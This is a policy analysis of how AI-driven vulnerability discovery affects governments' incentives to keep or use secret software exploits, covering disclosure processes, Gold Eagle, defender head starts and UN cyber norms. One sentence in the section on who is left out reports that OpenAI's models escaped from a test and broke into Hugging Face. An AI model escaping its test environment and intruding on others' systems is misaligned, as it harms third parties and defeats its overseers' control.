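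Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, argued in 2017 for keeping some flaws secret. He said intelligence agencies need them to watch terrorists and hostile states, and that rivals would not disclose theirs in return. Disclosure also puts defenders at risk, since attackers study the patch and strike those who have not installed it. In 2016 Dave Aitel, a former NSA researcher, and Matt Tait, who had worked for its British counterpart GCHQ, criticized the process for deciding which flaws to disclose. They doubted that two parties often find the same flaw. They also warned that once a flaw is public, its past victims can search their records for it and uncover old operations.

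Much of this dispute depends on how long a flaw stays secret and on who finds it next. Suppose a flaw is worth b a year to the agency that holds it, and lasts L years on average before someone else finds it. Let m be the chance that this finder attacks the agency's own country instead of telling the maker, and D the damage such an attack would do. If the country's own computer owners would install a patch promptly, keeping the flaw is better than disclosing it when

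b × L > m × D

The left side is the total intelligence the agency can expect. The right side does not depend on L, because someone will eventually find the flaw.

With b at 1, m at 10% and D at 30, the expected damage is 3, so the agency should keep flaws that last more than three years and disclose the rest. It would therefore keep a flaw with RAND's average life of 6.9 years. If only half the owners would install a patch, as Ledgett's argument suggests, disclosure prevents only half the damage, and the limit falls to 1.5 years. If a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing the exploit and doing the same damage with it, keeping the flaw adds an expected loss of 0.3 a year, and the limit rises from 3 years to about 4.3.

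### What AI changes

AI shortens L, at least for popular software, which favours disclosure. It may also raise or lower m. If defenders get the best models first and find most flaws before attackers do, m might fall to 2%. The expected damage would then be 0.6, and even a flaw that lasts only a year would be worth keeping. If attackers soon have equally good models, m rises and the case for disclosure becomes very strong. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Schneier (2026) shares an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, who writes that AI discovery is emerging in both the United States and China. She calls for governments and companies to coordinate disclosure and repair before adversaries exploit the flaws that AI exposes.

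The process is also slow for flaws that don't last long. If the agencies use all the time allowed, the notice, replies, discussion and disclosure take 20 business days, or four weeks. Waiting for the next monthly meeting can add about four more weeks. The table shows how many flaws would expire during an eight-week review or before the first yearly reassessment, based on the earlier formula for persistence.

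| Average life | Lost during an eight-week review | Lost before the first yearly reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 2% | 13% |
| 1 year | 14% | 63% |
| Half a year | 26% | 86% |

Reassessing a retained flaw once a year makes sense if flaws last seven years, but if they last six months, the review usually comes too late. By then, a researcher has reported the flaw or a rival may have been using it for months.

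The other difficulty is volume. By the start of September 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing had disclosed 2,300 flaws in 392 open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. That took about five months, while the US government disclosed 39 flaws in all of fiscal 2023. If an agency found flaws at Glasswing's rate, it would submit some 460 a month, and a board that spent two minutes on each would need 15 hours of meetings a month. The agency would probably want to keep only a few of them, and other agencies rarely have a reason to contest a recommendation to disclose. The hard cases are the flaws an agency wants to keep, and with AI it could find many more of those too.

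The charter requires the board to judge how likely others are to find a flaw. AI also makes this easier, because an agency can now test it with models instead of guessing.

### How a decision to disclose sets a deadline

If the board votes to disclose a flaw over the objections of the agency that uses it, the agency knows that the maker will hear within about seven business days and then need weeks or months to release a patch. Once a patch is certain and the targets will install it, persistence and stealth are both close to zero, so the agency gives up almost nothing by using the exploit. Under Axelrod and Iliev's rule, it should then use the exploit against any target that offers a net gain, however small. The attackers who rushed to break into Exchange servers in 2021 were in a similar position.

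An agency can predict the vote, and if it expects to lose, it has a reason to use the exploit as widely as it can before submitting it. The charter requires submission only as soon as is practicable. Outsiders would have trouble telling such early use apart from the practice Reuters described in 2015, in which the NSA used flaws first and disclosed them later.

Yearly reassessment has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose the board releases a fifth of its retained flaws each year, whatever the holders want. An exploit with an average life of 6.9 years then has a yearly persistence of 0.87 × 0.8, or 0.69, the same as one with an average life of about 2.7 years. In the example with stakes from 1 to 6, this lowers the threshold of use from 3 to 2. Strict reviews could therefore lead a government's own hackers to use exploits earlier, even without AI.

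The board could prevent this by banning new uses of a flaw from the day an agency submits it until the board decides, and permanently if it votes to disclose. The charter already allows the board to limit how agencies use an exploit, but no public record shows whether it has done so. A ban would lose some intelligence, but Aitel and Tait's warning suggests the loss is smaller than it seems, since an exploit used widely just before a patch would leave traces that victims could search for afterwards.

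Disclosures by private companies can also set deadlines for governments, as the early notice in OpenAI's plan does. Zorz reports that the software's maintainers decide who learns first under that plan. A government's own board therefore cannot vote to change the date. One such schedule can affect many targets. Quintin (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP runs nearly 70% of websites and that many sites went down in the week of the October episode.

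### Moving beyond case-by-case review

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the United States must change how it retains software flaws for offensive operations, because AI is about to find so many of them. In the Obama White House, Daniel oversaw the process for deciding whether to keep or disclose a flaw, and the paper's subtitle calls for moving beyond it. They write that the process began with the NSA, whose hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the software's makers. The security company Rapid7 also wants the government to update the process, and it calls for better public records of vulnerabilities and standard reports from AI laboratories on what their models can do.

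A standing rule could replace most individual reviews. Agencies would run the best available models over the affected software and immediately report any flaw the models find unaided, since others will probably find it soon. The board would then spend its time on the flaws that models miss. Agencies would repeat the test on their retained flaws whenever a laboratory releases a much better model, because old flaws then become much more likely to be discovered.

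Such a rule would also reduce use pressure by removing the flaws most likely to expire soon, leaving mostly flaws that their holders can save for later. But operators would resist giving up their half-days, which are valuable until they expire. An agency that wanted to keep its secret flaws off a company's servers would also have to test them with downloadable models, which are about half a year behind the best, so a flaw could pass the test and still be found by a newer model.

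### Gold Eagle

The equities process has not changed, but the government has built a new channel for flaws that AI finds. President Trump ordered it on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The clearinghouse was to check reported flaws, set priorities for patches, and coordinate scanning so that organisations do not search the same code twice. Companies take part voluntarily.

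The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle. It had already begun to receive reports of flaws from several industries, and open-source groups had joined. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA.

Outside experts agree more about the problem than about the remedy. FDD's *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), a think tank brief, accepts that AI finds weak points far faster than human analysts can. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) told its clients that key questions about the initiative remained open. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected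 Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. That would help, because most of Glasswing's findings are waiting to be checked and repaired, and a clearinghouse that only found more flaws would add to the backlog.

The clearinghouse's effect on early use depends on what happens to a flaw between the report and the patch. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's alert from September, lists the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name), which includes the NSA and Cyber Command, among the agencies that manage the clearinghouse. If reports go straight to the software's maker, Gold Eagle shortens the time that anyone, including the United States, can use exploits for those flaws. If the military's hackers may use a report before the patch is out, the clearinghouse also gives them exploits that stop working within weeks. Neither the order nor the announcement mentions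 the equities process or bars such use, and no public evidence shows that it happens. The government would lose little by publicly banning it, and companies would have more reason to report flaws.

### Early government access to models

The same order gives the government a way to see powerful models early. The NSA's director uses a classified test of hacking skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. The order rules out any licence requirement, but ten days after it was issued, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*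 (2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice.

In June the newsletter *Policy Pulse* said the main story was that the order provides for testing what models can do but sets no process for disclosing the flaws they find. It also objected that the 30-day period gets laboratories used to warning the government before they warn defenders.

The 30-day interval could increase or reduce the pressure to use flaws early. Suppose an agency spends it searching a popular browser. The trusted partners will then run the same model over the same code and find many of the same flaws. Any flaws the agency keeps will therefore be short-lived, and because it knows when the partners will start, it has a reason to use them within the month. The access terms may include limits on use, however, and developers could reduce the pressure by writing those limits so that the agency has to report what it finds.

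The agency could instead use the month to check the flaws it already holds against the new model. If the model finds a flaw that the agency has held for years, the partners will probably find it too. The agency can then report the flaw before a rival with a similar model uses it to attack American computers. This is probably the best defensive use of early access, and it requires no new law.

### Britain, China and the European Union

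Other governments have made different choices about who must report a flaw, and to whom.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US equities process (2017 charter) | Agencies that learn of a secret flaw | Submit it to a board that decides whether to disclose | Seven business days to disclose after a vote; yearly reassessment |
| UK equities process (published 2018) | GCHQ and the agencies that work with it | Review it, with disclosure as the starting point | Reassessment at least every 12 months |
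| China's vulnerability rule (2021) | Makers of network products | Report any flaw in their products to the industry ministry | 48 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting from September 2026) | Makers of digital products | Report flaws that attackers are already exploiting | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, 14 days after a fix for a final report |

The British process is the closest to the American one. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies discusses each flaw, and harder cases go to a board and then to a committee under the chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is the defensive part of GCHQ, so one organisation employs both the hackers and the official who oversees the hardest decisions. A judicial watchdog reviews how GCHQ applies the process. The process exempts flaws in products their makers no longer support, on the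 grounds that nobody would release a patch. These flaws are also among the longest-lasting, and their holders feel the least pressure to use them early.

China, by contrast, has required companies since September 2021 to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw within 48 hours of learning of it, usually long before a patch exists. Researchers may not share an unpublished flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker. In 2021 the ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba's cloud business for six months after an employee reported the severe Log4j flaw to the software's American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how such reports can reach China's Ministry of State Security. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to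 a rise in zero-day attacks by Chinese state groups, although a rise in one year could have other causes.

Under China's rule, the state learns of each flaw while the maker is preparing a patch, so it has a limited time to exploit the flaw. If a maker reports a flaw on the second day and takes 60 days to release a patch, the state has 58 days to build and use an exploit. An American agency that finds a flaw itself has no such deadline. China therefore has a strong reason to use each exploit at once, and little reason to worry about losing any one of them, because more reports arrive every week.

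The European Union requires makers to report a flaw only if attackers are already using it. The requirement took effect on 11 September 2026, and *Policy Pulse* lists the deadlines. Makers report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. While the law was in draft, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that it would create a collection of unpatched flaws that intelligence agencies could misuse or thieves could steal. The final law lets a national team delay forwarding a report if sharing it would be too dangerous.

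The European rule should affect early use differently from China's. It lowers the stealth of a used exploit, because one victim's discovery now reaches national authorities within a day, but it doesn't change the persistence of an unused one. In the worked example from Axelrod and Iliev's model, with a persistence of 0.8, cutting stealth from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the expected loss from using the exploit from 2.08 to 2.53. A holder with stakes of 3 would still use it, but by a narrow margin.

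## Giving defenders a head start, and the deadline this sets for attackers

A company whose AI model can find serious flaws may let defenders use it before it releases the model to everyone else. Attackers who get a similar model later should find fewer flaws. The company can do this without waiting for a law or a treaty. But every state that holds a secret exploit learns that a search has begun, and may decide to use the exploit while it still works.

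### Who gets the models first

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Through Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI verifies security workers' identities and then relaxes its model's safeguards for them. The special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly refuses fewer requests and is not much more skilled than GPT-5.5 (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

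Both companies have since widened access.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | About 50 organisations, to Mythos Preview |
| 7 May | OpenAI | Defenders of critical infrastructure, to GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 2 June | Anthropic | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 10 August | OpenAI | Approved people and organisations, in two tiers named Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red |
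| 3 September | OpenAI | Water utilities, grid operators, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers, at subsidised prices |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Approved organisations in three tiers, and individuals in the lowest |
| 5 November | OpenAI | A small number of approved customers, to GPT-6 Cyber |

The head start has been fairly short. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. But Schneier's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had already found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. OpenAI had made that model generally available about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. Schneier also suspects that Anthropic restricted Mythos partly because it could not afford to run it for everyone.

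GPT-5.5 has safeguards, so attackers gain more from a comparable model that they can download and run without safeguards. The think tank Aspen Digital reports the institute's estimate that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released for download in June, trailed the best models by four to seven months. At that lag, downloadable models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. Newer restricted models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, give approved defenders another lead, perhaps of the same length.

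A lead of four to seven months is about 120 to 210 days, but organisations take an average of 243 days to patch, according to Healey (2026) in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*. The average organisation would therefore still be patching when the lead ran out, even if defenders found every flaw and had a fix ready on the first day. Organisations move faster on urgent flaws. Aspen Digital gives a median of 43 days to fully resolve flaws that attackers are known to exploit, up from 32.

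### Who is left out

When Glasswing began, a town's water authority or a regional hospital had no official way to get such a model, as Krishnan (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*. He added that most lack the staff to act on what it would find. In June, Anthropic added power, water, healthcare and hardware organisations, but it chose partners for their reach. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so a small supplier of factory equipment would not qualify on that basis. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion in subsidised access and support to the kinds of organisations Krishnan described.

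Independent maintainers and researchers can now apply to Anthropic for wider access to Claude, but its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits individuals to the lowest tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for those in the lowest tier and none for those in the middle tier, where the model completed 34. A maintainer in the lowest tier may therefore be unable to use the model to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

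The countries in the June expansion, which included Japan, India, France and Australia, were friendly to the United States, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. The US government also helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier. Healey expects few states to welcome dependence on a handful of American or Chinese companies for their defence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

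Even a skilled company can lose access to AI models when it needs them. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Aspen Digital reports that the safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with its investigation, so the company ran the GLM-5.2 model on its own computers instead.

The choice of partners also determines which attackers lose their exploits. A fix in Windows protects users in China as well as in America, so excluded countries still benefit if they use the partners' products. But the partners don't search the software those countries make for their home markets. An American agency with exploits for a Chinese operating system would therefore lose little through Glasswing, while a rival that relies on exploits for American products could lose a lot.

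### What the announcements give away

Most of the flaws Anthropic announced in April were still unfixed, so it published cryptographic hashes for many of them. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Publishing one lets the company prove later that it already had the details, without revealing them now. Someone holding a secret exploit could not tell from the hashes whether Anthropic had found the flaw it relied on, but could see from the list of partners which products those partners would search.

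OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that OpenAI had found over 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel" (the core of an operating system) that could let an intruder gain higher privileges. The company had also found at least five flaws in a popular phone system and was still working with others to fix them.

Leaving out the product's name protects its users, but it may worry a larger number of exploit holders. If three kernels fit the description, and the search will remove half the flaws in one of them within a year, the persistence of an exploit for that kernel falls from 0.87 to 0.43. A holder who doesn't know which of the three it is would estimate 0.72. In the earlier example with stakes that double up to 32, a holder normally acts only at 16 or more. After the vague announcement, holders of exploits for any of the three kernels would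 act at 8. If OpenAI had named the kernel, only holders of exploits for that one would have lowered their threshold, but attackers would also have known which kernel to search with their own models.

This example again assumes that using an exploit halves its chance of survival. It also assumes that exploits that survive the year last as long afterwards as they used to.

### Four doubts about a rush

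*Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* was written by a forum user who admitted having no substantial background in cybersecurity. The user raised four doubts, some of which hold up better than others.

**AI may find different flaws from the ones that agencies value most.** There is little evidence either way. Attackers have exploited only two of the published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, which suggests little overlap with the exploits they use openly but reveals little about those that spy agencies hold. The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos*, an opinion article, asserts that a number of the flaws Mythos found were exploits that states had built over decades, but it gives no examples or evidence. The types of flaw do overlap. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that work together, and a chain of flaws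 in a phone system that gives a hostile app more control. States' most valuable exploits also target browsers and phones. Investigators could learn more by searching old network records for signs that someone used a newly patched flaw before its discovery.

**A high-value use may be worth waiting for.** This is the strongest of the four doubts, at least for exploits that a state is saving for a war. The state in the earlier example expects a war once in twenty years and has an exploit worth 1 in an ordinary year and 100 in a war. If it expects a single year of intensive searching, after which surviving exploits last as long as before, it should keep waiting unless the exploit's chance of surviving that year is below about 11%. The doubt is weaker for routine spying because waiting adds little to its value.

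The incentive to wait is also weaker if the holder thinks the change is permanent. With stakes that double up to 32, a persistence of 0.5 for one year lowers the threshold for using the exploit from 16 to 8, and a persistence of 0.5 in every year lowers it to 4. After a one-year drop, an exploit that survives is as valuable as before, so the holder still has a reason to wait.

**Holders may expect replacements soon.** The Cipher Brief predicts that every serious intelligence service will use its own AI to replace the access it loses. In the extension of Axelrod and Iliev's model, a state that can replace its exploits has less reason to hurry but uses them more freely, so the prospect of replacement does not imply fewer attacks.

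Attackers will also find it hardest to replace the flaws they lose in products that defenders have searched. Suppose defenders have used the best model to find 80 of a product's 100 flaws. If an older model can find 60, and 55 of those are among the 80, a state with the older model can find only five that defenders haven't. States that depend on downloadable models are in this position. They can still find plenty of flaws in software that nobody has searched, but those flaws may not give them access to the same targets.

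**Agencies probably saw the change coming.** Healey traces the warning to an automated hacking contest that the US military's research agency began a dozen years ago. The eventual winner, Mayhem, found nearly 14,000 distinct flaws in Debian, a version of Linux, and 250 of them were new. An agency that expected such tools to improve would have lowered its threshold gradually and had little reason to rush in April 2026. That would fit the lack of public evidence of a rush since then.

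But holders learned from the Glasswing announcement when the search would start and which products it would cover, details that a general expectation does not include. Some governments also knew sooner than others. Krishnan reports that Anthropic briefed the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Commerce Department before the launch, and partners had been using the model for several weeks by then. An agency that heard early could have used or reported its exposed exploits before its rivals knew of the search.

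### Ways to soften the deadline

Software makers could fix flaws without announcing a campaign. This works well for cloud services. For software on customers' own computers, attackers can study the patch, and owners who do not know it is urgent may put off installing it. Secrecy also stops defenders from warning each other. Quartz (2026) reported that in May the American congressman Josh Gottheimer objected to contracts that would restrict anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Quiet patching would reassure few holders now, since the companies have already announced their searches.

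Makers could instead release their fixes at the same time, so that anyone holding an exploit learns of the danger only when it stops working on well-run targets. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares October's flaws in PHP with the flaw Dan Kaminsky found in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. She expects AI to bring many more cases that involve several makers at once. Many makers patched the DNS flaw on the same day in 2008, but the details leaked within two weeks.

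Coordination gets harder as more organisations take part. If ten makers each have a 90% chance of being ready on the chosen day, all ten will be ready only 35% of the time. If 50 organisations know the secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Waiting for the slowest maker also leaves everyone else's customers exposed for longer.

Defenders could also fix the most dangerous targets first and announce the campaign afterwards, so that those targets are already protected if attackers rush to act. According to Aspen Digital, CISA tells federal agencies to rank flaws by how exposed the system is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. A ranking meant to limit the damage from hasty attacks would give more weight to what the target does, so military communications and hospitals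 would come before office software. Moving some fixes forward delays others, and capacity is already short. Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not design fixes fast enough. Krishnan notes that some of the most dangerous targets cannot wait for patches, because operators cannot shut down a reactor for every update, and recommends backup systems and manual controls for them.

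Companies and governments could also pay for installing patches. OpenAI wrote in June that vulnerability reports protect nobody on their own, yet most of the funding so far has been for AI use. Glasswing began with $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. Anthropic's later fund for fixing open-source flaws is $35 million in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that OpenAI's billion is also credits, access and training rather than cash. Credits can help a water utility write and test a patch, but they do not pay for engineers to install it during a planned shutdown. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a think tank report, recommends that Congress fund repairs for open-source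 projects, small firms and local utilities.

When defenders install patches faster, attackers have more reason to act before the deadline. If an exploit works on 400 targets and 100 remain unpatched a week after the fix, a holder who misses the deadline loses 300 targets. If only 20 remain, the holder loses 380. The holder therefore has about a quarter more to gain by attacking before the patch, but can do much less harm after it.

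Fixing the most dangerous targets first is probably the best of these measures because it limits the damage even if holders rush to attack. Paying for installation is worthwhile, even though it gives attackers a sharper deadline, if software makers also keep the period between private notice and public patch short. The Exchange attackers had several days to act on a warning, and a shorter period would have left them less time.

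### Clearing out old flaws, and what follows

The search for flaws in existing software may be a temporary stage. Some Glasswing partners already use Mythos to check new code before release, and if most software makers did this well, fewer flaws would reach customers. Suppose a product has 1,000 findable flaws, and each year searchers remove half of those remaining and new code then adds 100. After five years 225 flaws remain, and the number eventually levels off at 200. If checks before release catch 90 of each year's 100 new flaws, about 50 remain after five years, and the number eventually levels off at 20.

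In both cases a particular flaw has only an even chance of lasting another year, so exploits stay short-lived, but the stocks that states hold differ. During the clear-out, a state may lose an arsenal built up over many years, and every announcement reminds it of that risk. Later it would have few exploits to lose at once, but it would struggle to replace any it used. If models also stopped improving, the remaining flaws would be those that models miss, and some could last for years. If models kept improving, each new release would start another, smaller clear-out.

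Schneier expects the short term to be more dangerous, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. In the long term he expects defenders to have the advantage when both sides use AI, because models will write more secure software and fix flaws as part of normal development. His forecast depends on models writing good code, but CSIS cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time, so software makers would have to catch these too.

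Healey expects the near future to resemble the early 2000s, when worms spread through flaws that most computers shared. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm scanned over 90% of the internet in less than ten minutes, and he cites an estimate that worms caused over $250 billion in losses between 1999 and 2004. The problem eased after Microsoft stopped work on new Windows features for two months to retrain 8,500 staff in secure design, and after companies built layered defences.

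In such a period, attackers who want to hit many targets do well. Spies who need to stay hidden in one well-defended network still depend on deception, which Healey expects to remain hard even with AI. A state's incentive to use up its exploits may therefore lead more often to mass break-ins like the Exchange one than to careful sabotage.

Healey borrows former White House official Rob Joyce's image of a "great cleansing forest fire" that burns away old software, and hopes a healthier ecosystem will grow afterwards, though he is less confident of this than Schneier. Protection by AI would still depend on people and institutions acting on what the models find, and Healey thinks companies and governments have lacked the will to do so in the past. This protection could also depend on politics, as when the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

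Some old systems may never reach the later stage. Healey lists industrial equipment, medical devices, satellites, weapons and home routers among the systems outside the protection of AI defences. The Cipher Brief adds school districts, county water utilities and small electricity cooperatives, which run software that nobody has time to patch. If utilities replaced 5% of their remaining old controllers each year, about 60% of the present ones would still be running after ten years. These owners can still make some progress. After recent attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected utilities and states credits and technical help, and teams patched their systems without interrupting the water supply. But as newer software gets harder to break, attackers will have more reason to look for flaws in the old equipment that remains.

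## Agreements and norms that could reduce the pressure

A government can decide on its own which flaws to keep secret, and a company can choose who gets its models first, but calming a rival that fears being struck first takes some understanding between states. Such an understanding might make capabilities last longer, put some targets off limits, make the consequences of using a capability more severe, or reduce each side's fear of the other. No treaty can stop thousands of researchers with AI models from finding the flaws that capabilities depend on, so most proposals pursue the last three aims.

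### The United Nations norms

The broadest set of rules comes from the United Nations. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* lists six rounds of talks among small groups of government experts since 2004, followed by two rounds in a working group open to every member state. In 2015 the experts, who included Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and the General Assembly called on all its members to be guided by them. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), written by experts from 25 states, gives guidance on each norm.

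The norms are voluntary, and the experts wrote that they "do not seek to limit or prohibit action" that international law allows. A state that considers an operation lawful can therefore consider it compatible with the norms.

### Reporting flaws to the maker

Under one UN norm, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. In 2021 a UN group of government experts suggested that states could also adopt impartial rules for handling vulnerabilities, curb the trade in them, and protect researchers from prosecution. The American and British equities processes are examples of such handling rules, although they let agencies keep some flaws secret. The norm does not require a state's own hackers to report the vulnerabilities they find.

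The experts went much further in their guidance on a supply chain norm, suggesting that states could ban exploiting vulnerabilities that may compromise the confidentiality of systems. Taken literally, this would outlaw much of the spying that several of the 25 states do.

If more agencies reported the flaws they found, states would hold fewer exploits, but the remaining ones would expire sooner. For example, a foreign agency might have a 20% chance each year of finding the flaw behind a browser exploit. At the earlier rates at which makers fix browser flaws and owners install the fixes, the exploit's holder would have a 1.8% chance each year of losing it this way if the agency reports one flaw in ten, and a 16% chance if it reports nine in ten. A reporting norm would therefore increase the pressure on any state that ignored it to use its exploits early, although that state would also have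 fewer flaws to use.

Support for the norm on reporting vulnerabilities has not grown. States reaffirmed all eleven norms in the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The report's more detailed discussion covers infrastructure, supply chains and requests for help, but not the reporting of vulnerabilities. A proposal to include that norm lacked broad support, according to Digital Watch's account of the negotiations, *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

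A related norm is that states should not attack each other's computer emergency response teams, which handle incidents and often help coordinate patches, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. People who find flaws will be slower to report them if they suspect that a national team passes reports to spies, so the flaws will stay usable for longer.

### Sparing critical infrastructure

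The infrastructure norm has received the most attention. Under it, a state should not, contrary to its obligations under international law, conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Each state decides which of its systems are critical. The experts' examples include health care, power, water, finance, transport and elections. They also encouraged states to comprehensively review any of their own operations that might affect another country's infrastructure.

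This norm could make using a capability less attractive. In the earlier game between two rivals, using a capability now is worth 3 after subtracting 7 for retaliation. Waiting is worth 1.85 if exploits last a year on average. A norm would make waiting the better choice if breaking it brought the attacker a further penalty of more than 1.15, for example through sanctions or lost support from allies. That is about a sixth of the expected loss from retaliation. If exploits last half a year on average, the penalty would have to be about 2.3.

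The figures assume that breaking the norm carries no extra penalty once a war has begun. Some states want the rule to hold in war too. In July 2026 Pakistan's delegate told a UN meeting that health care, energy and water should be strictly off-limits in both peace and conflict (United Nations, transcript of the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). A rule that held in war would also make a saved exploit less valuable, so it would need a higher penalty, about 1.4, to make the state in this example wait.

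### The record since 2015

States that endorsed the infrastructure norm soon faced accusations of breaking it. In December 2015, five months after the experts finished their report, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and they attacked the country's grid again a year later. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with both attacks. Russia, which had taken part in the group that wrote the norm, denied responsibility.

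Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States links to the Chinese government, is a harder case. In February 2024 American agencies and several allies announced that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies found that these targets made little sense for ordinary spying and concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a major crisis or war with the United States. China denied involvement. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting in Geneva that their American counterparts took as an indirect admission.

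Even if the American account is right, Volt Typhoon may not have broken the norm. The norm covers activity that intentionally damages infrastructure or impairs its service, and the agencies described access that nobody had yet used for damage. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had made similar preparations by placing potentially crippling code inside Russia's power grid. President Trump called the report untrue.

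In the 2025 negotiations, the United States wanted the final report to express concern about malware that adversaries plant in infrastructure ahead of time, but Digital Watch reports that there was no consensus for including it. As exploits expire faster, states are likely to use them to plant access, and a rule against damage alone would still allow this. A rule against planting would remove that option, and a state with an expiring exploit would again have to use it destructively, report it or lose it.

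### Nuclear command systems

Many scholars think the first systems that states place off-limits should be those that control nuclear weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that the United States seek an agreement with other nuclear powers not to intrude on these systems. No such agreement exists between the United States, Russia and China.

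James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that a nuclear state might wrongly conclude that a rival is attacking its deterrent. The state might mistake spying for an attack, malware might spread by accident from conventional to nuclear systems, or a third country might have done the hacking. Even an unfounded fear of losing its weapons could give the state a reason to use them first. Acton considers shared norms and restraint by individual states the most practical short-term remedies.

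Such a rule would forbid attacks on the targets where striking first brings the greatest advantage. It would also work against overconfidence, since many teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame used an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command with little worry about escalation. But Acton has shown in earlier work that some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and conventional forces. A state that wants to blind its enemy's conventional missiles might have to attack a system on the forbidden list, so the rule would limit its options in a conventional war.

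Each nuclear state could check whether rivals were following the rule by searching its own networks for intruders. If it had a 10% chance each year of catching a given intrusion, it would have a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten that year. A rival running a large programme would therefore be caught before long, though it could hide a single intrusion for years. A total ban on entry would be easier to enforce than a ban on attacks, because the victim would not have to guess the intruder's purpose.

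### Hotlines and notification

States can reduce fear without giving up any capability. In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three channels for cyber incidents. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical information, the centres that already handled nuclear notifications would pass on formal questions, and a secure telephone line would connect senior officials at the White House and the Russian Security Council. The Obama administration reportedly used one of these channels in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.

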